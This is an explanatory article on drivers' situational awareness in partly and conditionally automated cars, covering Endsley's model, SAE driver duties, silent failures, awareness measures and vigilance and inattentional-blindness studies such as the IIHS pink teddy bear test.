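# Situational awareness in automated driving: detecting and understanding abnormal vehicle behaviour

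## Endsley's three levels and the driver of an automated car

Situational awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means, and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military flying, where aircrews used it in the First World War. American fighter pilots back from Korea and Vietnam reportedly called this awareness the "ace factor", because a pilot who anticipated the opponent's move a fraction of a second early tended to survive. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, adopted the concept in the 1980s and have since applied it to air traffic control, nuclear power plants, operating theatres and driving.

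The driver of an ordinary car steers, brakes and watches the road in one continuous activity. Partial automation takes over the steering and the pedals, but the driver must still watch the road and now has to watch the car as well. If the car drifts towards the verge or fails to slow for a queue, the driver has to notice, work out what is going wrong and act before it hits something. Researchers have tested how often drivers manage this, in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, and many of them describe the task using a model by the American engineer Mica Endsley.

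### Perception, comprehension, projection

Endsley published the first formal definition of situational awareness, which she calls "situation awareness", in 1988 and her full model in 1995. The model describes three ascending levels of awareness.

Perception is the lowest level. It covers the relevant "elements in the environment", which for a driver are nearby vehicles, lane markings, signs, the car's own speed and position, and the dashboard symbols that show whether the automation is on. Endsley limits these elements to a certain stretch of time and space, which for a driver grows with speed, from a few metres in a car park to several hundred on a motorway, where the car will cover that distance in ten seconds.

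Comprehension is understanding what the elements mean for the person's goals. A driver may see brake lights three cars ahead and the gap in front shrinking, yet not connect the two. A driver who connects them understands that a queue is forming and that the car needs to slow down.

Projection means using that understanding to predict what will happen next. The driver predicts that the gap will close in about four seconds and that the van alongside will pull out to escape the queue. In an automated car, the driver also has to predict whether the car itself will brake soon enough, just as they predict what other road users will do. People who steer and brake for themselves hardly ever have to predict their own car's behaviour, because they decide what it does.

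Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge and calls the process of acquiring it situation assessment. The process is circular, since what a driver already understands determines where they look next and how they interpret what they find. She also separates awareness from decision and action, because a driver who understands the situation may still freeze or choose badly, and one who misunderstands it may avoid harm by luck. An investigator can therefore ask whether a driver who hit something had missed the danger or had seen it coming and done nothing.

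In Endsley's model, limited attention restricts how much of a traffic scene a driver can take in. Goals guide where the driver looks, so someone who wants the next exit looks for signs. Conspicuous things, such as a horn or a flashing light, draw attention away from what the driver was looking for. Drivers need both kinds of attention, because looking only for signs can make them miss a cyclist, and reacting only to conspicuous things can make them miss slow changes, such as a lane line that fades over half a kilometre.

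A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and what it can do. Working memory holds only a few items at a time, and a novice who has to reason out each situation soon exceeds that limit. An experienced person uses a mental model to match the scene to a familiar pattern and recognises in one step what it means, how it is likely to develop and often how to respond. This shortcut does harm when the model is wrong. Experience with an automated car consists almost entirely of trips on which it worked, so a driver can form a confident model that includes very little about how the car fails. The model shapes the driver's expectations, which direct attention, so a driver who expects no failure does not look for signs of one.

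Too much work and stress degrade awareness, and so does too little work, because long idle periods reduce vigilance. Endsley's model is the most widely cited in its field, although critics complain that researchers infer a loss of awareness from an error and then use that loss to explain the error.

Endsley also drew up a list of the errors typical of each level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of incident reports from hospitals, sets the list out in ten entries. Translated to an automated car, they look like this:

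| Level | Error | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | Fog hides a stopped lorry |
| Perception | Data hard to detect | A small grey symbol replaces a small green one when the steering switches off |
| Perception | Failure to monitor | The driver reads a message |
| Perception | Misperception | The driver takes a stationary car far ahead for a moving one |
| Perception | Memory loss | The driver switched the steering off at some roadworks and has forgotten |
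| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | The driver never learned that the automation ignores traffic lights |
| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | The driver expects the car to behave like their previous one |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | The driver assumes the usual following distance, which someone else has changed |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The driver sees a sharp bend coming and has no idea how the car handles bends |
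| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | The gap ahead has held for ten minutes, so the driver expects it to go on holding |

Gaps in the driver's mental model appear under both comprehension and projection, so the same gap can cause either kind of error. An observer outside the car may have no way to tell which one occurred.

### What the driver has to do at SAE Levels 2 and 3

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, also uses "levels" to grade driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). "Level 3" may therefore mean projection by the driver, as in Endsley's model, or a type of automation on SAE's unrelated scale. Calling Endsley's levels by their names and writing "SAE" before every level of automation helps avoid confusion.

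The SAE levels sort automated features by who does which part of the driving. At Level 2, as with Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists what the driver must do "at all times": perform whatever part of the driving the feature does not, supervise the feature and intervene as necessary to keep the car safe, decide when it is appropriate to switch it on or off, and take over all of the driving immediately whenever required. These duties are demanding because a Level 2 feature detects and responds to only some of the objects and events on the road, and the driver must handle everything it cannot recognise.

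The next edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding to its inappropriate actions and otherwise completing the driving task. In one example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the vehicle ahead, notices in a bend that the system is not keeping the gap, and brakes. In another, a faulty brake caliper pulls an SAE Level 2 car slightly to the left whenever it brakes in slow traffic, and the driver corrects the steering or switches the feature off. Neither example includes an audible warning. The standard in effect requires all three of Endsley's levels for as long as the feature is on, because recognising an action as inappropriate takes comprehension and stepping in early enough takes projection. It does not require drivers to watch the road constantly, since ordinary drivers also look away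 for a moment to adjust the heating or tune the radio and still monitor well enough to drive.

Manufacturers have begun to sell SAE Level 3 cars, which do all of the driving under set conditions, for instance in traffic jams on motorways. While the car is driving, the person behind the wheel, whom SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", need not supervise anything. They must respond when the car issues a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", and the car continues driving for at least several seconds after the request. In the 2021 edition, SAE International gives an example involving worn lane markings. The car handles a short stretch of missing lines by following the vehicle ahead or a digital map, but it issues a takeover request when the lines later disappear for a longer stretch.

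The user must also respond to an evident failure of the vehicle, whether or not the feature issues a request to take over. In SAE International's example, a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic and the car pulls hard to the left; the user feels the pull and steers onto the shoulder. The user is not expected to notice, however, if the glass falls out of the left-hand mirror. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also warns that the feature may issue no request after a mechanical failure and that the driver must take over anyway. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) now includes this duty in its one-line summary of SAE Level 3, which states that human driving becomes necessary "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

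The standard calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring with an analogy: a person can become aware of a ringing fire alarm without having watched it. The analogy seems fair for a takeover request, which engineers can make as loud as they like, but less convincing for a burst tyre. A user absorbed in a film has to feel the car pull, realise that this is not an ordinary manoeuvre and find out where the other cars are, perhaps before the car reaches the next lane. SAE Level 3 requires only that the user be ready to perceive a strong signal before the failure, so a user who has not been following the traffic must begin comprehension and projection after it.

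*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the version of the 2021 standard published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, describes a "failure mitigation strategy" for when the user ignores a request for a prolonged time. The vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop along its path, possibly in a live traffic lane.

These duties describe the role that a system's design assigns to a person. SAE International states that the role does not depend on performance, so a driver who neglects to watch the road "still has the role of driver". Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do what the role demands.

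### Wrong actions, omissions and silent failures

An automated car behaves abnormally when it does something that a competent driver would not do in that situation, or fails to do something that a competent driver would. This definition covers more than technical faults. In the SAE standard, a "system failure" is a malfunction, and the term excludes temporary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that result from its design limits. For example, a feature that loses track of a worn lane marking may be working as designed, even though the car is heading for the verge.

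Some abnormal behaviour consists of wrong actions, such as swerving, braking hard on an empty road, or pulling into a gap that is too small. The driver can see these actions and feel them through the seat and the wheel, so perceiving them is usually easier than interpreting them. Sharp braking may be a fault or a sound response to something the driver has not yet seen.

Omissions are the opposite case. The car does not brake for a pedestrian, and for most of the approach there is nothing to see or feel, because it holds its lane and its speed just as it did a minute earlier. A little arithmetic shows how late the difference appears. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

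*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. Take a speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a pedestrian standing in the road. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres. Full braking on a dry road, at around 8 metres per second squared, takes about 12. Until the car is 32 metres away, then, a car that is going to brake smoothly and a car that is not going to brake at all look identical. Inside 12 metres no braking can prevent the collision. The 20 metres in between last 1.4 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice that the braking has not begun, decide that it is not merely late, and get a foot to the pedal.

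A driver who waits for proof of an omission therefore has little time left to respond. In practice, drivers catch omissions by foreseeing them from knowledge of what the car tends not to detect, which depends mostly on projection and the mental model behind it.

A silent failure comes with no warning. SAE International describes a failure that does come with one, in which a camera breaks in a car with automated steering. The car shows a malfunction message as the steering switches off, and the driver takes the wheel. That driver at least knows that something has happened. Omissions are usually silent because the automation can only warn of problems it detects, and software that has classified a pedestrian as a shadow, or a wrong line as the right one, has detected no problem. Wrong actions can be silent for the same reason.

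At SAE Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching silent failures. At SAE Level 3, the standard requires the automation to monitor its own performance, and the user must respond only to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. If the automation's self-monitoring misses a detection error and the user cannot feel anything wrong, nobody is responsible for catching it.

How well a driver copes with a silent failure depends heavily on what they were doing beforehand. Ordinary driving is a loop in which the driver looks, judges, steers, and looks again to see what the steering did. Each small correction lets the driver check the car's position and the road conditions. Automation removes the corrections, so the driver loses these checks. A driver is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the road or the automation because the car does the driving.

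Drivers fall out of the loop partly because people are poor at watching for rare events, and because watching engages the mind less than driving does. Many systems also show little of what they have detected or what they are about to do. Using a phone makes it harder to stay in the loop, but a driver can also be out of it while watching the road, or can follow the traffic closely and not know that the steering switched itself off a kilometre ago. In a note on systems that monitor the user, SAE International names "over-reliance due to complacency" as a form of misuse that such systems can counter, and it considers them useful mainly at SAE Levels 2 and 3. A loud warning can bring a driver back into the loop, but if the automation fails silently, the driver needs to have stayed in the loop.

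### A faded line and a barrier

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway with an SAE Level 2 feature switched on. An exit ramp splits off to the right. The wedge of tarmac between the lane and the ramp widens until it ends at a concrete barrier 150 metres, or five seconds, after the split. The line along the right edge of the lane has almost completely faded, but the line along the near edge of the ramp is fresh. The feature treats the fresh line as the edge of the lane and steers the car into the wedge to keep it centred. No warning sounds, and the green steering symbol stays lit. The feature's behaviour includes a wrong action, steering into the wedge, and an omission, not braking for the barrier.

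The driver may fail at perception. There are many cues, but most are faint or gradual: a line that thins out, another that veers away, a wheel that turns by a few degrees, a car that sits half a metre too far to the right. The barrier is solid, but at 150 metres it still looks small through the windscreen. The green symbol is easy to see but gives the wrong impression. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds after the split covers 60 metres without seeing any of this, which Endsley lists as a failure to monitor. A driver who looks ahead in low sun may also miss the line, because the data are hard to detect.

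The driver may also notice the drift but not understand that the feature is tracking the wrong line. They may think the car is wandering a little, as it has before, taking the exit because the navigation has chosen that route, or making room for a lorry on the left. Only a driver whose mental model is of a car that steers by painted lines is likely to identify the cause. Someone who believes that it steers by a precise map has a wrong model and will look for other explanations.

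Even a driver who understands all this can fail at projection, by not foreseeing that the car will hold its course until it hits the barrier. They may see that the car is following the ramp's line but expect it to correct itself because it recovered from its last three wobbles, which is over-projection of a trend. Or they may expect it to brake for the barrier, although owners' manuals commonly warn that such features may not respond to stationary objects at speed.

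Time spent on one level leaves less for the others. A firm swerve of two metres back into the lane takes about a second and a half, so the driver has to start it no later than three and a half seconds after the split. If the driver spends two of those seconds on the phone, one and a half remain for finding the wedge, understanding the drift, foreseeing the collision and moving the hands. The crash would look the same from the roadside whichever level had failed, but a more insistent alert might have saved the driver with the phone and done little for the one who thought the car was taking the exit.

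### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot tell what a driver knew from the outcome alone. One way to measure it is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The participant drives in a simulator, which freezes and blanks its screens at an unpredictable moment. The researcher then asks prepared questions about each level before the simulation resumes. In the barrier example, the questions might be where the car was in its lane, what it was using to steer, and where it would be in three seconds if nobody intervened. Because the computer has stored the true state of the scene, the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong and report the share of correct answers separately for perception, comprehension and projection.

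*Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) described two studies of SAGAT's validity and of whether its stops disturb the awareness they are meant to measure. It concluded that the method was not intrusive. The stops largely confine SAGAT to simulators, because traffic on a real road cannot be paused. Participants may also learn from the early questions what to look out for later.

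Self-rating scales avoid the interruption. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew and published in 1990. After the drive the participant rates ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, namely how unstable, variable and complex it was. Four concern the supply of attention: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The remaining three concern understanding, through the quantity and quality of the information and the person's familiarity with the situation. The researcher adds up each group and computes

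awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

which gives a score between −14 and 46. A driver who totals 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply scores 15 − (9 − 20) = 26. SART is cheap and works on a real road as well as in a simulator, but a driver who never noticed the faded line has no reason to mark down their own understanding.

Detection rates rest on behaviour. The researcher stages a known number of abnormal events and counts how many the driver reports, by pressing a button or speaking up. The figure means little without the false alarms, because a driver who presses the button constantly detects everything. Signal detection theory combines the two in a measure of sensitivity,

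*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of real events that the driver reports, *F* is the share of uneventful moments at which they also report one, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Two drivers may both detect 80 per cent of events. If one raises false alarms at 10 per cent of the uneventful moments and the other at 50 per cent, their sensitivities are about 2.1 and 0.8, and the second driver is mostly guessing generously. A report still shows only that the driver noticed something, unless the researcher also asks what it was.

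Eye trackers record where drivers look, for how long, and how soon after an event their gaze reaches it. A driver who never looked at a barrier almost certainly did not perceive it as a hazard. A driver's gaze landing on the barrier is weaker evidence that they did perceive it, because people can look straight at an object and take in nothing about it.

Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, or from the start of a silent failure, until the driver steers or brakes. It is the measure most directly related to safety, but it combines the time taken to notice, understand, decide and move. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may have understood the situation, or may have reacted to a jolt without yet knowing which way to steer.

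## A forty-minute watch for hazards the car cannot detect

Drivers can catch the hazards their car misses only if they keep looking for them, and on a long journey that means looking for hours while almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators, found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies of partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline in vigilance tasks comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off.

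Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, human factors researchers at Texas Tech University, wanted to know whether the same thing happens to someone supervising an automated car.

### Two experiments with stopped cars

In their first experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed. Most of the other cars at intersections along the route had stopped safely, but a few had stopped in dangerous positions, which the automation could not detect. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one of these hazards. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the 22 young adults detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They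 also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and afterwards they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

The follow-up, *Effects of Demands on Hazard Detection Performance* (2019), tested 60 licensed drivers, again for 40 minutes. A dangerous car protruded 0.38 metres into the driver's lane, about a tenth of the width of an American lane. Each car was visible for 325 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eyes rest on one point before moving on, so a driver who glanced away at the wrong moment would miss it.

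The researchers varied the difficulty of the task. Some drivers passed 15 stopped cars a minute and others passed 30. The side of the road where the cars appeared was predictable for some drivers and unpredictable for others. In every condition, 5.33 per cent of the cars were dangerous, so every ten minutes drivers met 8 dangerous cars among 150 at the slower rate, or 16 among 300 at the faster rate. Over the whole drive, each participant met 32 or 64 hazards.

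Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best close to 88 per cent of the dangerous cars, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). At that rate, a driver in the slower condition misses about one of the first eight. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the 40 minutes. Greenlee told KTTZ, a Texas public radio station, that the size of the loss was one of the biggest surprises of the research and depended on how difficult and complex the task was.

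### Why detections need false alarms beside them

Detections may fall because drivers get worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones. Drivers may also tell them apart as well as ever but want to be surer before they press, which would be natural to learn when nearly 95 per cent of the cars are harmless. The detection rate falls in both cases, so only the false alarms help to distinguish them.

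False alarms also matter because drivers have so many chances to make them. In the faster condition, a driver passes 284 harmless cars in ten minutes. A driver who presses for 10 per cent of them makes 28 false alarms, against 16 real hazards. If the car braked at every press, it would brake unnecessarily more often than it braked for a real hazard.

Vigilance researchers often combine the two rates in a sensitivity measure called *A′* ("A prime"), an alternative to the *d′* of signal detection theory that does not explicitly assume normal curves. With *H* and *F* again as the detection and false alarm rates, and *H* at least as large as *F*,

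*A′* = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / 4*H*(1 − *F*)

A driver who presses at random has an *A′* of 0.5, and a perfect driver has an *A′* of 1. Suppose a driver starts with a detection rate of 85 per cent and a false alarm rate of 15 per cent, which gives an *A′* of 0.91, and the detection rate then falls to 70 per cent. If the false alarm rate also falls, to 3 per cent, *A′* is still 0.91, and the driver has only become more cautious. If the false alarm rate stays at 15 per cent, *A′* falls to 0.86, and the driver has become worse at the task.

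Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring But Demanding*, came close to replicating the Greenlee experiments, with 117 participants who were mostly students. The participants watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive on a desktop monitor while 1,350 cars came the other way, about one every two seconds. When a car crossed the centre line, as 68 did, they had to press the space bar within five seconds. The table shows the averages for each quarter of the hazards. Bias runs from −1, for someone who always presses, to +1, for someone who never does.

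| Hazards | Detection rate | False alarm rate | *A′* | Bias | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.991 | −0.05 | 1.03 s |
| Second quarter | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.981 | 0.02 | 1.05 s |
| Third quarter | 93.4% | 3.5% | 0.973 | 0.07 | 1.12 s |
| Last quarter | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.978 | 0.11 | 1.11 s |

For the first quarter, with the unrounded rates of 0.9869 and 0.0267, the formula gives

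*A′* = 0.5 + (0.9602 × 1.9602) / (4 × 0.9869 × 0.9733) = 0.5 + 1.882 / 3.842 = 0.990

and for the last quarter it gives 0.979. The published figures differ in the third decimal place, presumably because they average each person's own *A′*. A drop of about 0.01 sounds like nothing, but *A′* is cramped at the top of its scale. The share of hazards that participants missed rose from 1.3 to 6.2 per cent, nearly five times as many.

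These participants became a little less able to tell the cars apart and also more reluctant to press. It is hard to say how much of each occurred, and Mishler and Chen urge caution with such measures when false alarms are this few. Near the top of its scale, *A′* does not separate the two effects cleanly. A driver with 95 per cent detections and 1 per cent false alarms has a *d′* just under 4. If this driver becomes cautious enough for detections to fall to 80 per cent, and nothing else changes, false alarms fall to about 0.1 per cent and *d′* stays the same. *A′* nevertheless falls from 0.985 to 0.950, which a researcher could easily mistake for a loss of ability. Among 284 harmless cars, false alarms would fall from about three to none, too small a change for the researcher to notice the mistake.

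### Boredom or overload

The decline over time has two competing explanations. One is boredom, which researchers call "underload". On this view, watching is so easy that arousal drops, the driver's thoughts drift, and the driver misses a dangerous car in full view. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich argued for this explanation in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, reasoning that monitoring is the only task left to the driver of a partly automated car. The other explanation is overload, in which watching is hard work because the driver has to judge car after car without a rest, and this uses up attention faster than it recovers.

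It matters which is right, because the remedies are opposite. A bored driver needs more to do and an overloaded one needs less.

Greenlee and colleagues favour overload as the explanation. According to Mishler and Chen's summary of the follow-up, drivers did worse when the demands were higher. If boredom were the cause, doubling the number of cars should have helped by giving drivers more to do. Participants in the first experiment also rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing, which seems inconsistent with boredom. In the KTTZ interview, the team said the experiment had "demonstrated" that the task's high attentional demands were the cause.

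"Demonstrated" is too strong. The result counts against the simplest version of the boredom account, which says that any extra stimulation helps. But a harder task can lower performance from the first minute without tiring drivers faster, so the overload explanation depends on whether performance declined more steeply under higher demands. Greenlee's remark that the loss depended on the difficulty of the task suggests that it did. Even so, mind-wandering could produce the same pattern, because daydreaming also takes up attention. A driver who daydreams may have enough attention left for an easy task, but the same daydream during a hard task makes the driver miss hazards. Mishler and Chen describe a theory of this kind, called the resource-control account.

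The follow-up also did not test a quiet road. Even in the slower drive, a car appeared every four seconds. McWilliams and Ward describe performance as an inverted U, poor when the driver has either too much or too little to do. Because the follow-up tested only busy conditions, it cannot rule out a problem when drivers have too little to do. In several of the studies McWilliams and Ward review, drivers rated their workload as lower after supervising automation than after driving themselves, and in one, drivers reported more mind-wandering.

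A later experiment by Greenlee's group, summarised in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), seems harder to explain as overload. Participants watched for unsafely stopped cars while either driving themselves or supervising the automation. When they drove, their performance did not change over time. When the car drove, they became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars and raised more false alarms. On a simple overload account, the manual drivers should have tired sooner, because they had to steer as well as judge hazards. A defender of that account could reply that steering keeps drivers' eyes on the road and makes watching easier. That is plausible, though it comes close to conceding that drivers need something to do. The extra false alarms do not fit boredom neatly either, because a driver whose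 attention has drifted should respond less often.

Mishler and Chen tested the boredom and overload accounts by asking some participants questions during the drive. One group heard eight simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look around for the answer. A control group heard none. Both sets of questions should help if the boredom account is right, and do harm if the overload account is right.

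Neither prediction came true. The trivia group detected 98.0 per cent of the 68 hazards, against 94.5 per cent in each of the other two groups, a difference of about two hazards. The questions about the road made no difference. Mishler and Chen conclude that both causes are at work. They suggest that any question makes the driver more alert, but that looking for a speed limit sign competes with looking for dangerous cars, and that the two effects cancelled out in the second group.

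This is a reasonable reading of an untidy result, although it explains the absence of an effect by assuming that two unobserved effects cancel out. The benefit of trivia was also limited to slowing the decline in detections and the increase in caution. The trivia group's *A′* was higher on average, but it did not decline detectably more slowly than the others'.

Researchers have not agreed on the cause since. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) still attributes the decline to cognitive underload, while Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, allow that workload can harm vigilance when it is either too high or too low. The cause may well depend on the road, since drivers miss hazards both when they are overloaded by having to judge a parked car every two seconds and when they are bored on an empty motorway.

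### From the simulator to the road

Hazards came far more often in the follow-up than they do in real driving. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of an automated vehicle on public roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours. Greenlee's drivers met a hazard every 75 seconds at the slower rate and every 37 or 38 seconds at the faster one, 120 to 400 times as often. McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent test events may keep drivers alert. If so, the simulator results overstate how well drivers supervise automated vehicles on real roads.

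The stream of harmless cars was unrealistic too. In an experiment with lighter traffic by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, 27 participants met only 25 oncoming cars in a ten-minute drive, or one every 24 seconds. They were more likely to look at roadside advertising billboards, and to recognise them afterwards, when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. They were probably not overloaded during automated driving, since they had attention to spare for the billboards.

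Greenlee's drivers also knew exactly what to look for. The researchers had told them that the hazard would be a stopped car intruding into their lane, and it was never debris, a pedestrian or a failure of the car's own steering. Knowing this probably inflated the detection rates as well. Drivers supervising a real automated car don't know in advance what the hazard will be, so an on-road test with unannounced objects gives a better idea of how much they notice.

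The short viewing time, however, made hazards easier to miss than they would be on a real road. A driver in town at 50 km/h who can see a badly parked car from 100 metres away has about seven seconds to notice it. Half a second of inattention was enough to miss a hazard altogether in the simulator, but on that street it would usually leave the driver time to notice the car. Mishler and Chen's participants, who had five seconds to respond, missed far fewer hazards than Greenlee's, though the two tasks differed in other ways. The 88 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many badly parked cars a real supervisor would notice. The decline over time is a more useful finding because it appeared in both laboratories.

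Pressing a button also requires much less of the driver than taking over. The driver does not have to move a foot to the brake, check the mirrors or choose between braking and swerving. A false alarm has no consequences, whereas a real driver who brakes hard for a harmless car may be hit from behind. In Endsley's terms, the button tests perception and the little comprehension needed to judge that a car is sticking out too far. It does not test projection, because the driver never has to foresee how the automated car will respond to the obstacle.

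Some experiments have come closer to the real task. McWilliams and Ward describe a simulator study of 168 drivers in which a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car, and the driver had to take control to avoid a collision. This was the only such event in the drive. Drivers who had been supervising the automation responded more slowly than those who had been driving.

Evidence from real roads is thinner. In an hour-long highway experiment, also in McWilliams and Ward's review, 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when they drove themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. The decline therefore also occurs outside simulators, although noticing a vibration is a different task from noticing a hazard. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) had criticised this kind of gap in an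 earlier review. They found little overlap between the widely cited vigilance decrement and the tasks that researchers set drivers, and major differences between the instructions and conditions in simulators and those on roads.

Researchers have since continued to study longer drives in real vehicles. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), 40 people each spent 50 minutes in an SAE Level 3 prototype on a closed test track, and some of them had a short conversation with an AI voice agent near the end. Like Mishler and Chen's trivia questions, the conversation was meant to counter fatigue from having too little to do, which earlier work had detected after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. But SAE Level 3 relieves the driver of watching the road, so the experiment is evidence about how tired people get in an automated car, not about how many hazards they miss.

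## An on-road test with a pink teddy bear

In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a test of whether drivers on a public motorway would notice an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket, mounted on the back of another car. The drivers were not expecting the bear, whereas those in the button-pressing experiments knew what they were looking for.

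The test relies on inattentional blindness, the failure to see a conspicuous object while attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had people watch a video of a basketball game and count the passes. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half the viewers did not notice. *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to find out how much of the road drivers notice while an SAE Level 2 system steers.

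### The drive and the questions

After a 15-minute practice drive with a researcher, each participant drove a 2019 Mercedes-Benz C300 alone for about an hour on Interstate 70 in Maryland. The car with the bear followed out of sight. At three points along the route it overtook on the left, stayed two to three car lengths ahead for about half a minute (almost a kilometre at the speed limit of 70 miles per hour), and dropped back again. Each time, the bear was in view about ninety times as long as each dangerous car in Greenlee's follow-up experiment.

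After the drive, a researcher asked whether the participant had seen anything odd about any of the vehicles in front. If the answer was vague or wrong, the researcher asked about the backs of the vehicles. Mentioning a bear, or just a toy, counted as correct. The researcher then asked those who remembered the bear how many times they had seen it, and only "three" counted as correct.

The researcher also asked about ten landmarks, such as a golf course and a weigh station. Only five were on the route, so a participant who claimed to have seen all ten would score 50 per cent.

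The 31 participants formed three groups. Eleven regularly used SAE Level 2 systems, on average four days a week, and drove with the Mercedes's system on. The other twenty were unfamiliar with such systems; ten drove with the system on and ten with it off. No regular users drove with it off.

### Why familiarity could help or harm

A driver new to the system has to work out what it is doing. They watch how it keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and wonder whether a twitch of the wheel was normal. This takes attention away from the rest of the road, and drivers under mental load tend to look around less. For a regular user, supervising the car is routine, so the automation saves effort and leaves more attention for other traffic. Mueller and colleagues expected this pattern because in ordinary driving, too, experienced drivers take in a scene more efficiently than novices.

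Regular use could do harm by making drivers complacent. Those who trust the system may stop checking it or pick up a phone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* described an earlier trial in which the odds of observing a driver disengaged more than doubled over a month of using Volvo's system.

Endsley drove a Tesla with Autopilot for six months and, as Mueller and colleagues recount, reported being more aware of the road with the system on. She also called the system an "enabler" of poor behaviour behind the wheel.

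### Who remembered the bear

Of the 31 drivers, 23 remembered the bear, and only 7 of those 23 knew that it had appeared three times.

Almost all of the regular users remembered the bear. Unfamiliar drivers with the system off were the next most likely to remember it, and unfamiliar drivers with the system on were the least likely. The regular users were also the most likely to get the number of appearances right. Schrader (2021), in *Drivers New to Automated Assists More Often Missed a Giant Teddy Bear*, reported that more than twice as many drivers failed to recall the bear in the last group as in either of the others. Eight drivers failed in total, so the numbers for regular users, unfamiliar drivers with the system off and unfamiliar drivers with it on must have been either 1, 1 and 6 or 1, 2 and 5.

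| Group | Drivers | Did not recall the bear (inferred) | Landmark score | Knew the route well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users, system on | 11 | 1 | 73% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar, system off | 10 | 1 or 2 | 61% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar, system on | 10 | 6 or 5 | 75% | 80% |

At face value, the recall figures support the view that familiarity with the system helps. The landmark scores fit that view less well, because the unfamiliar drivers with the system on were the worst at remembering the bear but the best at remembering landmarks. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the route, since twice as many of these drivers knew it well as in the group with the system off. That is probably right for this group, but it does not explain why the regular users also beat the group with the system off by 12 points, since about the same share of each knew the road. Perhaps automation gives drivers more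 time to look at landmarks. The difference may also be noise, because each driver answered only ten questions and 12 points is about one landmark per driver.

### What 31 drivers can show

Mueller and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and said that the small sample limited statistical testing. Seven of the 20 unfamiliar drivers did not recall the bear, whether the split between the groups was five to two or six to one. Suppose the system made no difference and those seven would have failed in either group. By a rough calculation, randomly assigning the 20 drivers to two groups of ten would still produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 35 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as six to one about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence that automation made the newcomers less likely to recall the bear is therefore very weak if the split was five to two and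 suggestive if it was six to one, a difference of one driver.

The contrast between regular users and newcomers, both with the system on, is stronger. The same calculation gives about 6 per cent for one failure against five, and about 2 per cent for one against six.

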